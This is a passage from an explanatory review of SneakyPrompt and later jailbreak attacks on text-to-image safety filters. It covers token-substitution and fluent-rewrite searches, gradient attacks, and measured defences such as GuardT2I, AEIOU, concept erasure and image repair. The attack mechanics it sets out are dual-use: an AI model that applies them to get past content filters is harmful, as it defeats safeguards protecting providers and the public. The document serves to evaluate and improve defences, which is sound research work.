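Li and colleagues also tried the transferred prompts on GPT-image-2, a commercial OpenAI model. The service produced images for 82% of them, but few were clearly unsafe. When it made four images per prompt, one detector flagged at least one image for 11% of prompts and another for 33%. Judging by the percentages, the sample was only 45 prompts. The best attack in the study reached 27% by the first detector and 40% by the second. The detectors disagreed so much that any single success rate is hard to interpret, even when a study does check the images.

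### From odd tokens to fluent text

SneakyPrompt's replacements often look like nonsense, which a defender could try to detect. One measure of this is perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts a text poorly. For prompts targeting Stable Diffusion's original filter, Dong and colleagues measured an average perplexity of 860 for SneakyPrompt and 38 for JailFuzzer.

JailFuzzer uses language models to rewrite the whole sentence fluently instead of swapping a few tokens. PromptTune also uses a language model, and further training on examples of successful rewrites improves it. Once trained, it can produce a new prompt without querying the image generator, whereas SneakyPrompt starts a new search for each prompt. JANUS, another newer attack, adjusts a probability distribution over tokens instead of using a large language model.

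The two approaches can also work together. When Jiang and colleagues started SneakyPrompt's search from a prompt that PromptTune had rewritten, its bypass rate against the text classifier rose from 46–88% to 96–98%, and the average number of queries fell from 6–11 to 2–4.

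## Defences and how they have been tested

The first version of SneakyPrompt often replaced a sensitive word with an invented one, such as "mowwly" for a cat. Its developers, Yuchen Yang and colleagues, suggested in May 2023 that a provider could respond by blocking every word that isn't in a dictionary. They also warned that a later attack might get around this defence by searching only among meaningful words, and by November they had tried such a search.

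### Blocking unfamiliar words

For the final version of the paper, Yuchen Yang and colleagues added a filter that rejects any prompt containing a non-English word. They then limited the attack's search to the 10,000 most common English words. Three-word sequences drawn from that list still give the attacker 10¹² possible replacements for a sensitive word.

The new filter did little to stop the attack. Adding it to Stable Diffusion's original filter left the one-time bypass rate at 100%, raised the average number of queries from 9.51 to 12.65, and lowered the re-use bypass rate from 69.35% to 65.51%. Adding it to the text classifier helped slightly more, lowering the one-time rate from 78.84% to 73.61%. The new filter worked much better against TextBugger, which relies on misspellings, cutting its one-time rate from 100% to 36.38% when combined with the original filter.

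The paper does not report how many harmless prompts such a filter would block. It would probably block many, because people put names, foreign words and typing errors in their prompts.

The first version also proposed checking each token's embedding separately, so that the harmless words around a sensitive one can't dilute it, but the team did not test this. The cat prompt with "glucose" suggests one difficulty. The word on its own has nothing to do with cats, so if the generator draws a cat because of the whole sentence, a check on single tokens would detect little.

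### Reading the generator's own embedding

A more promising approach is to check the text encoder's output for prohibited meaning before any image is generated. The image generator works from that output, so if a strange prompt produces a cat, the output must represent a cat in some way.

Liu, Khakzar and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Guard*, turned this into a blocklist of concepts instead of spellings. They left the text encoder as it was and trained a small network on top of it to bring a prompt close to any listed concept that it contains. A language model wrote the training examples in pairs, such as "a man gets murdered" and "a man gets kissed", so that the network would learn which part of the sentence matters. The guard blocks a prompt p if

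$$\min_{c}\; D(h_c, h_{p,c}) < \gamma,$$

where h_c is the embedding of concept c, h_{p,c} is the embedding of the prompt as seen in relation to that concept, D is the cosine distance and γ is a threshold. A provider can add a concept to the list without retraining.

Yang, Gao and colleagues, in *GuardT2I* (2024; a different Yang from SneakyPrompt's), translate a prompt's embedding back into words. They trained a language model on 10 million image captions and their embeddings, without using any adversarial prompts. The guard searches the translation for 25 prohibited words and compares it with what the user typed. The translation should be quite different from an adversarial prompt but nearly the same as a harmless one. For example, "A rose pattern with many different flowers" became "A rose pattern with many different flowers and roses".

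The comparison accounted for nearly all of the guard's ability to detect SneakyPrompt's prompts. Yijun Yang and colleagues measured each check by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random adversarial prompt as more suspicious than a random harmless one. The word list scored 53%, close to the 50% expected by chance, while the comparison alone scored 97%. So the guard mainly detects mismatches between a prompt's wording and its embedding. This works well against SneakyPrompt, which inserts odd tokens, but newer attacks such as JailFuzzer write fluent sentences, which may translate back more faithfully and so be harder to detect.

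Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *AEIOU*, argue that the final embedding is the wrong place to look, because by then the encoder has mixed the prohibited meaning with everything else in the sentence. They look at the attention heads instead, which are parallel units inside each layer of the encoder that pick out different information. For each head they compute a direction

$$u = S^{-1}(\mu_{\text{NSFW}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}),$$

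where the two μ are the head's average outputs for NSFW and harmless prompts, and S measures how much the outputs vary within each group. This is linear discriminant analysis, a standard way to find the direction that best separates two groups. The guard measures how far a new prompt points along u in each head, averages the results and blocks the prompt if the average exceeds a threshold. This takes less than a millisecond with the CLIP encoder that Stable Diffusion uses.

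Wang and colleagues compared their guard with eight others. The middle column covers prompts they generated with SneakyPrompt's public code, and the last column covers ordinary photo captions.

| Detector | SneakyPrompt prompts caught | Harmless captions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 63% | 0.1% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 81% | 1.2% |
| AWS Comprehend | 77% | 7.3% |
| Aliyun Text Moderation | 0% | 0.2% |
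| NSFW text classifier | 90% | 35.3% |
| Detoxify | 73% | 17.8% |
| Latent Guard | 24% | 14.0% |
| GuardT2I | 88% | 7.8% |
| AEIOU | 99% | 0.9% |

The two columns are best read together, because any detector can catch more attacks by blocking more of everything. The NSFW text classifier was apparently the hardest for SneakyPrompt to bypass in the original experiments, but here it blocked more than a third of the harmless captions, which would make it unusable in a product.

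OpenAI Moderation's results depend heavily on its threshold. It caught only 63% in this test, at a setting that almost never blocked a harmless caption. Yijun Yang and colleagues instead adjusted each detector until it caught 95% of SneakyPrompt's prompts. OpenAI Moderation then blocked 4.4% of harmless prompts, slightly fewer than GuardT2I's 6.5%. To catch 95% of the prompts from some other attacks, GuardT2I had to block many more harmless prompts, up to 42%.

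AEIOU's result is impressive, but the test was fairly easy. Judging by the percentages, the sample contained about 103 SneakyPrompt prompts, and the guard missed one. The harmless captions describe everyday photographs, and the team had removed any that contained sensitive words. A real service also receives prompts about surgery, classical sculpture and war films, which a guard is more likely to block by mistake. GuardT2I's developers report false alarms on rare words, including a prompt that mentioned the language Malayalam.

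### Letting the attacker adapt

Most of these figures come from testing defences on prompts that had already been generated. This is a weak test of a defence against SneakyPrompt, which works by trying again after a block. GuardT2I let through 9.89% of the prompts released with SneakyPrompt (apparently 9 out of 91), but those prompts were not generated with GuardT2I in place.

Wang and colleagues ran a new SneakyPrompt search against their guard, AEIOU. They built the guard into Stable Diffusion 1.4, gave SneakyPrompt 100 target prompts and generated images from the prompts it found. Three people then judged whether each image was NSFW. The attack succeeded for 46% of the target prompts when the only defence was a check for sensitive words, and for none of them when AEIOU was in place.

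The original paper reported a 100% bypass rate against a keyword blocklist, based on the number of prompts that passed. In this test, people looked at the pictures, and only 46% of the target prompts led to a prohibited one. The two tests used different set-ups, so the gap isn't an exact measure, but it supports the suspicion that bypass rates overstate how well the attack works.

Wang and colleagues attribute the zero to SneakyPrompt replacing only a few tokens, which leaves much of the prohibited meaning in the rest of the sentence. Two weaknesses of the attack also contribute. The policy network has almost nothing to learn from when a guard blocks everything, and the search stops early because a run of blocks soon takes it to its limit on replaced words. For an eleven-word prompt with one sensitive word, it stops within 15 of the 60 permitted queries.

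A more patient attacker might therefore do better, but the study doesn't include the obvious test of brute force with thousands of queries. Even for the attack it did test, no successes in 100 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%.

Both teams also tried a stronger opponent. They modified MMA-Diffusion, an attack that uses gradients to find prompts, and gave it full knowledge of the guard. The attacker has to satisfy two demands at once: the prompt must keep its prohibited meaning for the image generator and look harmless to the guard. In the GuardT2I test, a weight α set the balance between them:

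$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{generator}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{guard}}.$$

As α increased from 0.2 to 0.8, the share of prompts that passed the guard rose from 33% to 71%, but the share of passing prompts that still produced NSFW images fell from 36% to 13%. The best compromise let 62% of prompts through, and 26% of those produced NSFW images, for an overall success rate of 16%. Doubling the effort, to about half an hour per prompt, raised the highest overall success rate to 24%.

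AEIOU stopped SneakyPrompt completely, but the modified attack still succeeded for 28% of prompts. That attack assumes the attacker has a copy of the text encoder and knows how the guard works, which is realistic for Stable Diffusion once the guard is public, because the encoder already is.

### Training on successful attacks

Both versions of the SneakyPrompt paper suggest adversarial training, which means adding adversarial prompts to a filter's training data. Yuchen Yang and colleagues did not test this defence, and they expected attackers to find new prompts that would bypass the retrained filter, as attackers have done with other kinds of classifier.

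Wang and colleagues took 25 prompts that had got past the AEIOU guard, gave each 50 times the normal weight and recomputed the directions. The success rate of the gradient attack fell from 28% to 6%. If the 25 prompts came from the same 100 targets as the test, the 6% makes the guard look more effective than it is. The prompts that still succeeded were also further in meaning from their targets, which suggests that the attacker had fewer workable prompts to choose from.

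Training AEIOU on adversarial examples doesn't seem to be essential. A version trained only on ordinary NSFW prompts still detected 98% of SneakyPrompt's prompts. The encoder apparently represents the two kinds of prompt similarly, even though they look very different to a person.

### Removing the concept from the model

The guards described so far do not change the image generator. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), a survey, classes them as external safeguards, as opposed to internal safeguards, which change the generator itself. The main internal safeguard is concept erasure. A well-known method, ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), retrains the model so that when a prompt names the unwanted concept, each denoising step moves the picture away from it. SafeGen, which Yuchen Yang helped to develop, changes the layers that relate parts of the picture to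 one another but not those that process the prompt, in the hope that rewording the prompt will make less difference.

Yuchen Yang and colleagues argue that their attack also applies to models that have had a concept erased, because it needs only closed-box access and doesn't depend on where the safeguard is. The search loop can still run on these models, but the task is different because an erased model returns a harmless picture instead of refusing. The attacker therefore gets a similarity score for every query, and the search can succeed only if the model can still draw enough of the concept.

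The tests suggest that a model modified with ESD can still draw quite a lot of the content ESD is meant to remove. In a new search by Wang and colleagues, ESD cut SneakyPrompt's success rate from 46% to 5%. Yijun Yang and colleagues found a rate of 28.57% with the released prompts, even though they had not been adapted to ESD. The studies used different versions of Stable Diffusion and different prompts, so the true rate is uncertain and may lie outside the range between these two results.

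Attacks built for erased models succeed much more often. In the same GuardT2I study, prompts from Ring-A-Bell produced NSFW images from the ESD model 98.6% of the time, and prompts from P4D 79.2%. Their developers probably released the prompts that had worked best, which would inflate these rates. Still, a model that had lost the concept could not have drawn it at all. Retraining seems to stop the usual words for a concept from producing images of it, but not some other prompts.

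Removing unsafe images from the training data would limit what the model itself learns to produce. However, Yuchen Yang and colleagues point out that users could then describe the content in other terms, for example by asking for red liquid instead of blood.

Erasure blocks no harmless prompts, but it can affect every picture the model makes, which developers of guards often cite as its main drawback. The results in *GuardT2I* give this objection little support. On FID, used there to measure image quality, the erasure method ESD scored 49.24 and the unaltered generator behind GuardT2I scored 52.10, where lower is better. A stronger objection is that the ESD model in this test had only nudity erased, so violence would need separate treatment.

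### Checking the picture

Image classifiers have the advantage of checking the generated image itself, regardless of how the user worded the prompt. SneakyPrompt still bypassed the image classifiers in the original experiments. Checking only after generation also wastes computation on images that are then blocked.

Dhoot, Dhiman and colleagues (2026), in *GuardPaint*, check the picture while it is forming and repair it instead of refusing. The process has four steps:

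1. Near the end of generation, when shapes have become visible, a small network called the auditor examines the unfinished picture for nudity and violence.
2. If it finds any, it marks the region.
3. A second model repaints that region in five different ways.
4. The auditor scores the five versions. The best one replaces the original if it is safer, still fits the prompt and has no visible seams. Otherwise generation continues with the original.

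The defence lowered SneakyPrompt's success rate from 7.00% to 1.79% on Stable Diffusion 1.5, but only from 8.25% to 6.99% on FLUX.1-dev, a newer image generator. Dhoot and colleagues took the "before" figures from an existing benchmark instead of measuring them again, so a drop as small as the one on FLUX.1-dev may be due to differences in set-up and not the defence.

The auditor is the weak point. On images held back from training, it detected 89% of violent images but only 78% of those with nudity. It also classed about 3% of safe images as unsafe. Such a mistake triggers an unnecessary repair rather than a refusal, which adds seven to eight seconds per check on Stable Diffusion and about twenty on FLUX.1-dev.

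An attacker would also be less likely to notice the defence, because a repaired picture looks like one that passed the filter with a low similarity score. The search could still use that score to look for prompts that the auditor misses. Dhoot and colleagues describe adaptive attacks on the auditor as an open threat.

Combining defences helps if they fail on different prompts. In the AEIOU study, the gradient attack succeeded on 28% of prompts against the guard and 10% against ESD. If the failures were independent, about 3 of the 100 prompts should have beaten both, but none did.

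### Watching the account

SneakyPrompt's search is easier to detect than a single prompt because it sends a series of requests that are identical except for a few strange words, and the filter blocks many of them. A provider that paused an account after five blocks in a row would stop the search when it first widens. Strong filters and account monitoring would also reinforce each other, because a better filter produces longer runs of blocks.

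None of the defence studies above tested this, so there are no figures for how many attackers it would catch or how many ordinary users it would lock out. The second figure matters because a harmless prompt can also be blocked repeatedly, as the one about Donald Trump and the pool was, and a user who kept trying it would have looked much like an attacker.

Monitoring would do little against attacks that send few queries to the product, such as PromptTune or the offline variant of SneakyPrompt. An attacker can also spread a longer search over several accounts, and somebody who reuses a published prompt may never trigger a block.

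### How the companies responded

Yuchen Yang and colleagues reported the attack to OpenAI through its online portal and by email, but OpenAI did not reply. The team published its code but put the NSFW images and some of the prompts behind a password. In November 2023, MIT Technology Review reported that the team's prompts no longer worked on DALL·E 2 but that Stable Diffusion 1.4 remained vulnerable.

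When DALL·E 2 changed, OpenAI may have improved the filter in general, or it may have blocked the particular prompts it had received. Blocking known prompts stops their re-use but does little against a new search, because a single word has about 25 billion working replacements, judging by the brute-force results on Stable Diffusion. Only a new search on the updated product could have shown which explanation was right, and it is probably too late to run one now that OpenAI has withdrawn DALL·E 2.

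Anyone can download Stable Diffusion 1.4 and run it on their own computer. Stability AI can improve later versions, but it cannot repair the copies people already have. Those users don't need SneakyPrompt because they can switch the filter off. The filter is therefore an effective defence only when someone else runs the model as a service.

Commercial products have moved towards several layers of defence. According to Liu and colleagues, DALL·E 3 combines blocklists, a language model that processes the prompt and a classifier that checks the image. An attacker needs a single prompt that gets past all of them. This fits the JANUS study's results on DALL·E 3, where most SneakyPrompt prompts that passed the text filter still failed to produce an explicit image.
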